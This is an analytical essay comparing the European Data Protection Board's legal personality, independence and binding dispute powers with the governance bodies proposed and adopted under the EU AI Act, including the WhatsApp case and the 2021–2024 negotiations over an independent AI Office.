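# The European Data Protection Board as a model for the EU's AI Board

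## What the European Data Protection Board is and what it can decide

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the EU body in which national data protection authorities work together to keep the application of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, consistent. When the EU negotiated its AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, between 2021 and 2024, some negotiators wanted a central AI body that, like the EDPB, would be independent, have legal personality and be able to settle disputes between national regulators. The Act created a weaker body, which leaves open whether the EU should have modelled it on the EDPB.

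The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the text.

### Members, staff and tasks

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) established the Board. Each member state sends the head of its data protection authority or a representative, and a country with several authorities, such as Germany, appoints a joint representative. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a separate body that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also has a seat, but only a limited vote in disputes. The Commission may attend but has no vote. The members elect a chair and two deputies from among themselves by simple majority for a five-year term, renewable once.

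Under Article 68 the Board has legal personality, so it can hold rights and duties, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Under Article 69 it must act independently and may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. The Commission's influence is limited to asking the Board for advice and setting a deadline for the answer.

The EDPS supplies the Board's secretariat, whose staff prepare the Board's meetings and draft its decisions. Although the EDPS supplies them, these staff answer only to the Board's chair and have separate reporting lines from their EDPS colleagues. In a note from early 2015, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2015) listed more autonomy for these staff among its changes to the draft GDPR.

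Article 70 of the GDPR lists 25 tasks for the Board, one of which includes issuing binding decisions. Most of the others involve giving guidance or advice, such as guidelines on how to set fines, advice to the Commission on amending the GDPR, and an opinion on whether a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough.

Some of the Board's opinions can lead to binding decisions. Under Article 64 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority must submit its draft to the Board before adopting any of six kinds of measure, such as approving standard contract clauses for sending data abroad. The Board adopts its opinion by simple majority within eight weeks, or fourteen if the case is complex. The authority must take "utmost account" of the opinion and state within two weeks whether it will change its draft. If it refuses to follow the opinion, any other authority concerned,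 or the Commission, can refer the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

### Legal personality, independence and binding power

These three properties are separate, though people who argue about EU bodies often assume they come together. Legal personality concerns what a body can do in its own name, independence concerns who can give it orders, and binding power concerns whether others must obey it.

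The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, brought the national authorities together until the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. It was named after the article of the 1995 Data Protection Directive that set it up. The directive required it to act independently but gave it only advisory status, so national authorities could disregard its opinions. It had no legal personality, and the Commission provided its secretariat. It was still influential. For example, the EDPB applied the Working Party's 2017 guidelines on fines in the WhatsApp case, described below.

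The EDPB is independent, has legal personality and can make binding decisions, but authorities do not have to follow its guidelines. It is as independent when it publishes them as when it settles a dispute, and it has the same legal personality. An EU body can also have binding powers without its own legal personality. The Commission has none apart from the Union's, yet it imposes heavy fines on companies under competition law.

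Of the three, legal personality seems to matter least for what a regulator can achieve. It lets a body sign contracts and appear in court, but the EDPB has it and still borrows its staff. A demand for "a body with legal personality" therefore specifies little about how much power that body would have.

The governments were already working on binding decisions for the EDPB well before the final negotiations over the GDPR, so Parliament did not have to force the idea on them at the last minute. A note from the Council presidency, written ahead of a ministers' meeting in March 2015, concerned "legally binding EDPB decisions" and the time limit for challenging them in court. The Council settled its overall negotiating position only that June.

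### How the Board settles a dispute

Binding power matters most in cross-border cases. According to EUR-Lex's *General data protection regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's official summary, a company deals with a single authority, in the member state where it has its main establishment. This arrangement is called the "one-stop shop", and the authority is called the lead authority. For many large American technology companies, the lead authority is Ireland's.

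Article 60 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers the first stage. The lead authority investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, broadly those of countries where the company's use of data affects people. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what is wrong with the draft and what risk it poses to people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to object again. If it rejects one, it must refer the case to the Board.

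The Board then has one month to decide, by a majority of two thirds of its members. This period starts only when the chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete. The Board can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still has no decision, it gets another two weeks, during which a simple majority is enough and the chair's vote breaks a tie. On paper, then, the Board cannot deadlock. The national authorities may not decide the disputed matter in the meantime.

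The Board addresses its decision to the national authorities and never orders the company directly. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Article 65 FAQ* (2021), the chair notifies the authorities once the decision has been translated, which can take a few weeks, and the responsible authority then has at most one month to adopt a final decision that carries out the Board's. The company must obey that national decision. An authority that disagrees with the Board's decision has two months from notification to ask the EU's court to annul it.

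The same procedure also covers disagreements over which authority should lead and cases where an authority ignores a Board opinion or fails to ask for one. In exceptional circumstances, an authority can impose provisional measures in its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Other authorities can also ask for one if the competent authority has failed to act. The Board must decide within two weeks, by simple majority.

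### The WhatsApp case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp Ireland on 10 December 2018. It examined whether the company told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including people who did not use WhatsApp but whose phone numbers it obtained from its users' contact lists. The Irish authority circulated its draft decision on 24 December 2020 and proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million.

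Eight authorities objected: those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal, and two from Germany (the federal authority and Baden-Württemberg's). The Irish authority offered compromises, but none satisfied everyone, so it referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board on 3 June 2021. The Board adopted *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) on 28 July.

Much of the dispute was about how to calculate a fine. When linked uses of data break several GDPR rules, the total fine may not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement. The Irish authority had found three infringements and read this clause to mean that it should fine only the gravest. The German, French and Portuguese authorities objected that a company would then pay the same for three infringements as for one. The Board agreed with them, interpreting the clause to mean that the gravest infringement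 determines the maximum fine, but all the infringements count in setting the amount within that limit.

The authorities also disagreed about the role of turnover. The GDPR ties the maximum fine for a large company to its worldwide annual turnover (4% for the more serious infringements), and WhatsApp argued that turnover was relevant only to that maximum. The German authority thought the proposed fine would be "hardly noticeable" to a group of Facebook's size. It counted 326 million users and 125 million non-users, so the fine came to at most 11 cents per person affected. The Board held that authorities could consider the whole group's turnover when setting the fine itself, as well as the maximum, because otherwise the fine might not be a deterrent.

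The Board did not accept every objection. Hungary and Italy wanted it to treat the infringements as intentional, but it found no objective evidence that WhatsApp had meant to break the law. It dismissed Poland's objection to the size of the fine without considering its merits, because the Polish authority had not explained what risk the draft posed. The German authority also argued that WhatsApp had no lawful basis for processing non-users' data. The Board did not decide this either way, because the Irish authority's file did not contain enough to establish an infringement. In such disputes the Board works from the lead authority's file, so a narrow investigation limits what the Board can later find.

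The Board ordered substantial changes to the Irish authority's decision. The authority had to add several infringements, including a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency. It had to treat non-users' phone numbers as personal data even after WhatsApp had converted them into codes by lossy hashing, which discards part of the information. It also had to give WhatsApp three months to comply instead of six and set a higher fine, though the Board left the amount to the Irish authority. On 2 September 2021 the Data Protection Commission (2021) announced a fine of €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range and about 50 cents per person by the German count.

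The Working Party probably could not have achieved this result. It could have published an opinion criticising the Irish draft, but the Irish authority had already rejected objections from eight of its peers and could have rejected the opinion too. WhatsApp went to court, and in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) the Court of Justice of the EU held its challenge admissible and sent the case back to the lower court to rule on the merits.

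The process as a whole was much slower than the Board's part in it. The Board took eight weeks from referral to decision, but the Irish authority had already spent two years reaching a draft and more than five months discussing it with the others. Outside the urgency procedure, the Board cannot make a lead authority work faster. The EU has since adopted new procedural rules that include deadlines for completing investigations and, according to MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025), apply from 2 April 2027. The rules also add an early resolution procedure for complaints and, as the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* describes, an electronic file on each case that other authorities can use to prepare their objections.

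### Why data protection authorities must be independent

EU constitutional law requires data protection authorities to be independent. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, one of the Union's two founding treaties, empowers Parliament and the Council to make rules on personal data and requires independent authorities to oversee compliance with them. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees everyone the protection of their personal data, also requires independent oversight. Article 16 is still the legal basis for new data protection laws, including the procedural rules that the European Parliament (2025) adopted in October 2025.

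The main reason is that governments are among the largest users of personal data. Tax offices, police forces and health services all hold it, and an authority that took orders from a minister would be supervising its own superiors. The Court of Justice interpreted independence strictly in *Commission v Germany* in 2010. The German states had put the authorities that supervise private companies under ordinary state oversight. The 1995 directive already required "complete independence", and the Court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach that requirement, since an authority under oversight might adjust its decisions in advance to suit the government.

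Neither the treaty nor the Charter mentions a European board, but a data protection board that can order independent authorities to change their decisions more or less has to be independent itself. Otherwise, the Commission or a group of governments could instruct the EDPB and, through it, every national authority. The treaty does not require a central board to have binding powers, since it was compatible with a purely advisory Working Party for years. Nor does it call for a central body with legal personality.

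The treaties have no matching clause for the authorities that check the safety of machines, toys or medical devices, and the AI Act borrows many of its mechanisms from product safety law. Where an AI system processes personal data, Article 16 applies to that processing and the data protection authorities keep their role. For the rest of the Act, supporters of an independent central body had to argue for it on its merits.

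## Proposals for the AI Act's central body, April 2021 to June 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. National authorities would enforce it and meet in a European Artificial Intelligence Board. Over the next two years, Parliament's negotiators made this Board independent, then replaced it with a separate EU body that could issue binding decisions. They removed most of that power before Parliament voted.

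### The Commission's advisory Board

The European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022) sets out the Commission's original wording next to Parliament's first amendments. Under Articles 56 and 57 of the proposal, the Board would have a membership resembling the EDPB's, made up of the heads of the national supervisory authorities, or officials of similar rank, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. But the Commission would chair the Board, convene its meetings, prepare its agenda and do its administrative work. The members could adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, but only with the Commission's consent. The proposal gave the Board neither legal personality nor any guarantee of independence.

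The Board was to give the Commission "advice and assistance". Under Article 58 it would share good practice, help national authorities work in similar ways, and issue opinions and recommendations, for example on technical standards. The Commission's stated aim was a "smooth, effective and harmonised implementation" of the law.

The Board had no part in settling disputes between national authorities. The Commission kept that role for itself through the Union safeguard procedure, a mechanism from product safety law. The procedure starts when a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the market, finds that an AI system breaks the rules and orders the company to correct it. If the company does not, the authority restricts or withdraws the system in its own country and informs the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, and if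 nobody does, the measure counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission has nine months from the original notification to decide whether the measure was justified. If it was, every member state must take the system off its market. Otherwise, the first state must withdraw its measure.

The AI Act provided for binding decisions in cross-border disputes from the start, but left them to the Commission. Under the GDPR, the authorities themselves decide, and an objection to a lenient draft decision can trigger the procedure. The AI Act's safeguard procedure begins only once an authority has restricted a product. An authority that thinks a neighbour is doing too little cannot challenge that inaction, but it can restrict the product in its own market and so bring the matter to the Commission.

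### The reply from the data protection authorities

The Commission asked the EDPB and the EDPS for an opinion the day after it published the proposal, and they answered on 18 June with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). They objected mainly that the Commission would sit on the Board, chair it and hold a veto over its rules of procedure, because they thought a European AI body should be "independent from any political influence". They wanted the Board to have more autonomy, a clearer legal status, and the power to act on its own initiative and propose changes to the list of high-risk systems.

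The EDPB and EDPS argued mainly for the AI Board's independence. They also noted that the Board had no enforcement powers, and asked for it to be given "sufficient and appropriate powers". Their one concrete suggestion was that, where an organisation was active in more than half of the member states, the Board could designate the national authority responsible for enforcing the Act for its AI system. They did not propose that the Board should decide the substance of a dispute, so it would still have had less power than the EDPB.

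The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor also had a stake in the outcome, because they wanted member states to appoint data protection authorities as the national supervisors under the AI Act. They argued that these authorities already applied the GDPR to AI systems that use personal data, had experience in assessing risks to fundamental rights, and would spare companies from dealing with two regulators. The heads of the national supervisors were to make up the AI Board, so under this plan it would have had nearly the same members as the EDPB. A stronger and more independent AI Board would therefore have given the bodies recommending it a larger role, though this does not refute their argument.

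Their legal argument was narrower and stronger. The Commission had relied on Article 16, the treaty clause on personal data, as the legal basis for limiting police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques, but the proposal did not clearly provide the independent oversight that this clause requires. This argument supported independent supervision of one part of the Act, but it did not establish what kind of central body the rest needed.

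### An independent Board that could only recommend

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the bill jointly. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache were the rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. In their draft report of 20 April 2022, they accepted most of the criticism about independence. They proposed that the Board "act independently" and elect a chair and two deputies from its voting members for three-year terms, renewable once. It would adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, without the Commission's consent. Each member state would have one vote. The EDPS and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency would sit on the Board without voting, and the Commission would still provide administrative support.

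The rapporteurs proposed that each member state choose its own national supervisor, rather than giving the role to the data protection authorities. If a state chose a different body, that body would have to work closely with the data protection authority.

A new Article 59a dealt with cases involving several countries. The lead authority would come from the member state where the provider or user of the AI system was established, or where the provider had appointed its representative. The authorities would try to reach a consensus. If a serious disagreement remained, they would notify the Board, which would have three months to issue a recommendation. The authorities could have ignored that recommendation, although the rapporteurs described the Board as a place for "arbitration of disputes", and arbitration normally ends in a binding decision. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor,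 had similarly lacked the power to bind national authorities.

The rapporteurs gave the real power to the Commission. It could open proceedings, on the Board's recommendation or on its own initiative, in any of these situations:

- an AI system appeared to infringe the Act on a wide scale across the Union;
- it presented a risk likely to affect at least 45 million people;
- authorities in two or more member states had failed to act on a suspected infringement.

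Once the Commission stepped in, the national authority would lose its right to investigate unless the Commission asked it to. The Commission could inspect premises without warning, reverse engineer AI systems, request source code, ban a system and impose penalties. The rapporteurs said they had modelled this on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to address "enforcement problems that have been observed in other governance setups". They probably had the GDPR in mind, though they did not name it. If so, they had chosen a different remedy for the data protection system's weaknesses.

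They did borrow from the GDPR elsewhere. They cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, explaining that this would match the GDPR. Their requirement that national supervisors "remain free from external influence, whether direct or indirect" repeats the wording of Article 52 of the GDPR. They named no model for the Board. An elected chair with two deputies resembles the EDPB's arrangement, but this is weak evidence of copying, since many bodies elect their officers that way.

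### Binding decisions enter Parliament's drafts

The Legal Affairs Committee advised Parliament's two lead committees on the Act. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), drafted by the German member Axel Voss and dated 12 September, would have made the Board an independent body with its own legal personality and secretariat. If national authorities seriously disagreed, the lead authority would notify the Board, which would issue a binding decision within three months.

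The committee clearly borrowed from the GDPR. It called its procedure a "consistency mechanism", the GDPR's name for the EDPB's opinions and dispute settlement. It told national authorities to provide "mutual assistance" and carry out "joint operations", the titles of two neighbouring GDPR articles. It based the choice of lead authority on the company's "place of central administration", the phrase that begins the GDPR's definition of a main establishment.

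Unlike the EDPB, however, the committee's Board would not have been independent of the Commission. The Commission would have chaired it jointly with a representative of the member states, and so would have helped to run a body that decided disputes between independent national authorities. The committee was also unsure that the Board would be enough, and wanted the Commission to consider, within three years of the Act's application, whether the EU needed a full agency instead.

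Benifei and Tudorache circulated a new draft on governance around the start of November 2022, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from eco, the German internet industry association. The news site Euractiv had obtained the draft. According to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, which retold Euractiv's report, the rapporteurs wanted to replace the Board with an independent AI Office that would have its own legal personality, staff and funding, and would answer to Parliament and the Council. If national authorities disagreed severely, the Office would have to issue a binding decision "on the enforcement competencies" within three months.

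On that account, the independent AI Office would have decided which authority was competent, but not whether a company had broken the law or what penalty it should face. The EDPB can make binding decisions on all three. The Legal Affairs Committee had set no such limit on its Board. The rapporteurs' draft therefore gave its central body a narrower binding power than the committee's opinion had two months earlier, although the draft is often remembered as the high point of Parliament's ambitions for such a body.

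The idea had support inside and outside Parliament. The 14 shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for the other committees and political groups, broadly backed an independent office at a meeting on 9 November, according to a later issue of eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also welcomed it. Its paper *The case for an EU AI Agency* argues that a central body of experts could keep up with a fast-moving and opaque technology, train national authorities and help small companies to find funding. The paper compares such a body with the European Atomic Energy Community and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It does not mention the EDPB, so its support for a central body was not an endorsement of the EDPB's way of settling disputes. The alliance expected the body to issue binding decisions on technical standards and on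 sandboxes, the controlled environments in which companies test AI systems under supervision. But according to Competition Policy International, the rapporteurs had proposed only opinions and recommendations on those subjects.

The main objection was cost. Conservative members of Parliament had already resisted an AI agency for budgetary reasons, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* adds that some member states had resisted one.

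### The Council's Board and the cutback of February 2023

While Parliament's negotiators moved towards an independent office, the governments kept the Board. Their diplomats reached a draft agreement on 18 November 2022, as Wallace (2022) reported in *EU's AI Act advances as diplomats strike draft deal*. On 6 December, ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach, its position for the negotiations with Parliament. The Board would remain advisory, with one representative from each member state, one of whom would chair it.

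This addressed half of the data protection authorities' complaint. The Commission would no longer chair the Board, but the Board would be made up of member state representatives rather than independent authorities like those in the EDPB.

After a long session of Parliament's negotiators on 15 February 2023, the rapporteurs circulated another set of amendments on 24 February that considerably reduced the role of the independent AI Office. The Office would now support joint investigations, while the Commission would issue the binding decision when national authorities disagreed over a system that broke the rules. Bertuzzi (2023), writing for Euractiv, suggested that the rapporteurs were "possibly" responding to concerns about a lack of resources.

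That is a journalist's guess. It is reasonable given the earlier objections about the budget, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The independent AI Office kept its own staff and a long list of duties, which would probably have cost more than settling occasional disputes. The Commission's proposal also already included a safeguard procedure, so the negotiators could return to it without designing anything new.

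The February draft left the independent AI Office with one power to settle disputes. If an AI system complied with the Act but still posed a serious risk, the office would decide whether a national measure against it was justified. Bertuzzi thought this inconsistency came from the political negotiations. The draft also gave the office a European pool of experts that national authorities could use. He traced this idea to data protection and noted that the Council had already included it in its text, so both sides were following the data protection example.

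### The text Parliament adopted in June 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full text, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal in January 2024 (European Parliament, 2024), describes the independent AI Office in much more detail than any earlier draft described the Board.

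Article 56 would make the central body "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a seat in Brussels and adequate funding and staff. A management board would run it, with one voting representative from each member state's supervisory authority. The Commission, the EDPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Fundamental Rights Agency would attend without a vote. The voting members would elect a chair and two deputies for four years, renewable once. An executive director would manage the secretariat and could not take instructions from any government or other body. An advisory forum would include companies, civil society and academics.

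The voting rules of Parliament's proposed office resemble the EDPB's, but the organisation as a whole looks more like an ordinary EU agency. It would have had an executive director and a management board, which the EDPB lacks, and on paper it would have had more control over its staff than the EDPB has over the staff it borrows.

Article 56b gave the office 19 tasks, nearly all of them advice, coordination and monitoring. It would monitor foundation models, Parliament's term for large models that companies can adapt to many uses, and keep a record of unusually large training runs. In serious disagreements between authorities it would "serve as a mediator". A mediator cannot impose an answer, and this role was weaker even than the Board's power to issue a formal recommendation in the 2022 draft.

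Parliament also changed the rule on lead authorities, with Article 59a giving the lead to the authority of the member state where the infringement took place instead of the one where the company was established. This would have prevented one country from handling most of the cases against large companies, as Ireland does under the GDPR. But a company that sells the same AI system throughout the EU can infringe the Act in many countries at once. The article did not settle which authority should lead in such cases and only required the authorities to seek a consensus. Parliament's text no longer included the rapporteurs' earlier paragraphs on referring disagreements to the central body.

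Parliament kept the safeguard procedure in Article 66 and left the decision to the Commission. It shortened the Commission's deadline from nine months to three, or to 60 days when the dispute concerned a prohibited use of AI. But in ordinary cases other authorities also had three months to object, and both periods started with the same notification, so an objection on the last day would have left the Commission no time to decide.

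Under Article 66a, an authority that suspected a widespread infringement, or one likely to affect at least 45 million people in more than one member state, could ask other authorities to join an investigation. The independent AI Office would coordinate it, but national authorities kept the powers to investigate. In the 2022 draft, a risk to that many people would have let the Commission take over the case. By 2023, Parliament had dropped that enforcement chapter and also weakened the independent office's role in settling disputes.

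The office's remaining binding power was in Article 67, which covers systems that comply with the Act but still pose a serious risk. Under paragraph 4, the Commission evaluates a national measure and the AI Office "shall decide" whether it is justified. Under paragraph 5, however, the Commission communicates "its decision" to the authorities concerned. The negotiators most likely inserted the office into the Commission's original wording and did not adjust the rest. The two paragraphs could mean that the office decides and the Commission passes the decision on, but a company or government that disliked the decision would have had good grounds to dispute who was entitled to make it. Article 67 also lacks Article 66's requirement that a state withdraw an unjustified measure.

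Parliament voted for an independent office with legal personality but almost no power to make binding decisions. Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate* still counted the office's larger role as a key change from the Commission's and Council's versions. Tudorache told Agence Europe before the vote that the one or two years until the Act took full effect would serve to prepare the office.

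Parliament based its new chapter on complaints closely on the GDPR, but departed from it on the role of the board. Article 68b gives people a remedy if an authority does not inform "the data subject" about a complaint within three months. "Data subject" is the GDPR's term for a person whose data somebody processes, and it has no obvious place in a rule about complaints against AI systems in general. The article also covers court cases against a national authority's decision. Article 78 of the GDPR requires the authority to send the court any earlier opinion or decision of the EDPB in the matter. Parliament copied this rule almost word for word, but replaced the EDPB with the Commission.

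## The settlement of 2023 and 2024 and the arguments for and against it

Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiations on the final text of the AI Act, called trilogues, on 14 June 2023, immediately after Parliament's vote. By then both Parliament and the Council wanted the Commission to settle most disputes between national authorities, but they still disagreed about whether the EU needed a separate central body and how to regulate foundation models.

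### How the negotiators settled governance

Spain held the Council's presidency from July 2023 and negotiated for the governments. It briefed their ambassadors in a series of notes, all titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). By 25 September, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on nearly all the articles on monitoring and enforcement, including the one on the Union safeguard procedure, but had put off governance as a higher-level political issue. They had therefore largely decided who would settle disputes before they bargained over the independent AI Office.

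The presidency of the Council of the European Union outlined a compromise in a note of 17 October. A new AI Office would enforce the rules for foundation models and for widely used systems built on them. It could demand documents, investigate, and suspend a model as a last resort. It would present itself as a "self-standing organisation", but the Commission would host it. National authorities would supervise other AI systems, and the AI Board would coordinate them and advise the Commission.

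The presidency chose the Commission because the office could draw on expertise the Commission had already built up to enforce other digital laws, and because the EU would avoid the cost of setting up a new body. The presidency also suggested that levies on the largest models could pay for extra staff. Parliament's representatives opposed funding the office through a fee, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

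Negotiators still disagreed about enforcement after the October round. IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* quoted Kai Zenner as saying they were "still rather far away" on such matters. Zenner was an adviser to Axel Voss, who had drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion.

On 28 November the presidency circulated a full compromise text, which the Council of the European Union attached to its note. The text took the articles on the Board from the Council's position and the advisory forum from Parliament's. The presidency lengthened the Board's list of tasks to give governments "a stronger coordination role". In several governance articles, the drafters wrote "[Commission/AI Office]", leaving open which of the two to name.

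The last trilogue opened on 6 December. The negotiators provisionally settled the rules for foundation models in a first session of 22 hours, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, and reached a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. The deal put the AI Office inside the Commission and kept the Board as a coordination platform, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* describes.

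Parliament's negotiators do not seem to have explained publicly why they gave up a separate body. My best guess is that they traded it for stronger enforcement, which fits the texts. The independent AI Office in Parliament's June 2023 text could do little more than monitor foundation models, whereas the Commission's office would have real powers over the companies that make them. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of rules for these models, so Parliament may have cared more about securing an enforcer than about keeping it outside the Commission.

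The Commission set up the AI Office before the Act became law. In January 2024 the office's autonomy was still under discussion, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024), dated 24 January, made it part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, and subject to the department's annual management plan. Its officials would come from existing staff. The French finance ministry said it would welcome part of the office in France. Wherever the office was located, the ministry intended to be closely involved in its work because the office was "a service and not an agency", according to Mangin's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

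### The Act as adopted in 2024

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 3(47), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 148*, defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that references to the office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". The AI Office therefore has no powers separate from the Commission's. Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI through the office and requires member states to support the office.

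The European Commission's *Article 65* sets out the Board's membership and procedures. Each member state appoints one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. One of the representatives chairs the Board, and they adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. The EDPS attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it also provides the secretariat, convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. The November draft had also made the Fundamental Rights Agency and the EU's cybersecurity agency observers, and had let the Board appoint the advisory forum. The final Act dropped both agencies as standing observers and gave the appointments to the Commission.

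Under Article 66 the Board advises the Commission and the member states, helps national authorities work in similar ways, and can issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative, but none of these is binding.

The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It alone enforces the rules for these models, and it can request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 89 allows it to take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance, and the law firm CMS points out that it is therefore not confined to the ordinary tools of product inspectors. The Commission also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model.

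For other systems, the Act keeps the Union safeguard procedure, now in Article 81. The Commission has six months to decide, which is a compromise between its own proposal and Parliament's. For prohibited uses of AI, the Commission has 60 days to decide, and national authorities have 30 days to object.

Article 112 leaves the institutional question open. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has sufficient powers. In its general review of the Act, due by August 2029, it must also consider the "possible need for a Union agency". The Commission will therefore have to judge whether to give up part of its own role.

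The final Board has less in common with the EDPB than Parliament's independent office had:

| | EDPB | Independent AI Office (Parliament, June 2023) | AI Board (final Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members | Heads of national data protection authorities, or their representatives, and the EDPS | Management board with one representative of each national supervisory authority | One representative per member state |
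| Chair | Elected by the members | Elected by the voting members | A member state's representative |
| Secretariat | EDPS staff who answer to the Board's chair | Its own, under an executive director | The Commission's AI Office |
| Can act on its own initiative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Binding power | Yes, in disputes between authorities | Almost none: one unclear power over systems that comply with the Act but pose a serious risk | None |

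### One dispute under four sets of rules

Suppose a Dutch company sells software throughout the EU that ranks job applicants. The Spanish authority finds that poor training data causes the software to mark down women who have taken career breaks. The company refuses to correct the problem, so the Spanish authority orders the software withdrawn. The Dutch authority thinks the software is lawful and objects.

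Under the GDPR, Spain could not normally have acted alone. If the company decides how to use the applicants' data, the Dutch authority leads the case and drafts the decision, and Spain must object to the draft if it disagrees. If they cannot agree, the EDPB decides whether the company broke the law, and the Dutch authority must carry out that decision. The EDPB could require a ban on the processing, the GDPR's closest equivalent to a withdrawal.

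According to Competition Policy International, Parliament's late-2022 draft would have sent the dispute to the independent AI Office, but the Office would have decided only which authority was competent. If the draft kept the safeguard procedure, the Commission would have ruled on the withdrawal.

Under the June 2023 text, the Commission would have had three months from Spain's notification to decide whether Spain's order was justified. The independent office could have offered to mediate. It would have had a say in the decision only if the software complied with the Act but still posed a serious risk.

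The final Act also leaves the decision to the Commission, which has six months to make it. If the Commission finds Spain's order justified, the other member states must restrict the software too; otherwise, Spain must withdraw the order. The AI Board can give its opinion, but neither Spain nor the Netherlands has to follow it. If the Dutch company had also built the general-purpose model that its software uses, the AI Office would have supervised the system from the start.

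### Arguments for the EDPB model

Supporters of an independent body object that the Commission has a conflict of interest. Under the January 2024 decision, the AI Office must "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI", but it also investigates AI companies. A regulator responsible for helping an industry grow may be reluctant to punish it. Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, defended the double role, saying the EU needed to look at "the two sides of the coin", according to ERA Portal Austria (2024). His argument supports having a regulator that understands the industry, but it does not explain why one office should both promote and police it.

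The Commission's conflict between promoting AI and regulating it is real, but a board of national regulators would not necessarily remove it. Governments promote their AI companies too, as French, German and Italian resistance to binding rules for foundation models showed. The EDPB avoids this problem because EU constitutional law makes its members independent of their governments. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but in most areas they can still be part of a ministry. Giving the EDPB's powers to the AI Board with its present members could therefore have put 27 regulators with conflicts of interest in place of one. A simpler remedy would be to move the promotional work to another part of the Commission, although the same commissioner might still be responsible for both.

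In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) argue that national authorities may interpret the Act in "highly idiosyncratic fashions", as they think Ireland's did with the GDPR. They regard the Board's inability to overrule national decisions as a significant gap. They worry most that a government with weak democratic controls could use facial recognition to suppress protest without its own authority intervening.

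Their comparison with the EDPB omits the safeguard procedure, which already lets the Commission correct some national decisions. That procedure does not cover their own example, however, because Spain can restrict a dangerous product on the Spanish market but has nothing to restrict when another country's police watch that country's citizens. The EDPB's dispute procedure would not help much, because it covers cross-border cases under the GDPR, and police data falls under a separate directive that gives the EDPB only an advisory role. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law, and the Council presidency relied on this power when it discussed facial recognition in October 2023. To close the gap completely, the EU would need a central body that could open domestic cases itself, which the EDPB cannot do.

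Novelli and colleagues also mention Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, which other data protection authorities did not copy. Italy acted under the GDPR, whose board has binding powers, but this did not prevent the divergence. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the one-stop shop did not apply to it.

The argument from expertise is easier to accept. Few public authorities can afford many AI specialists, and regulators who meet regularly can share what they know. But they can do this through a board without legal personality or binding powers. The final Board has standing groups for market surveillance authorities and for the authorities that oversee product certifiers. A scientific panel of independent experts can also advise member states, sometimes for a fee. A board that settles disputes might attract more senior people and force them to study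 the details, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Arguments against it

Most of the AI Act's enforcement rules come from product safety law. Under that law, national authorities need not be independent of government, and the Commission has long decided whether one country may keep another's product off its market. Parliament accepted part of this premise. In a recital in its June 2023 text, it stated that product safety law would continue to apply to AI systems (Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, 2023, compares this text with the other versions). The presidency thought market surveillance worked well and wanted to preserve it.

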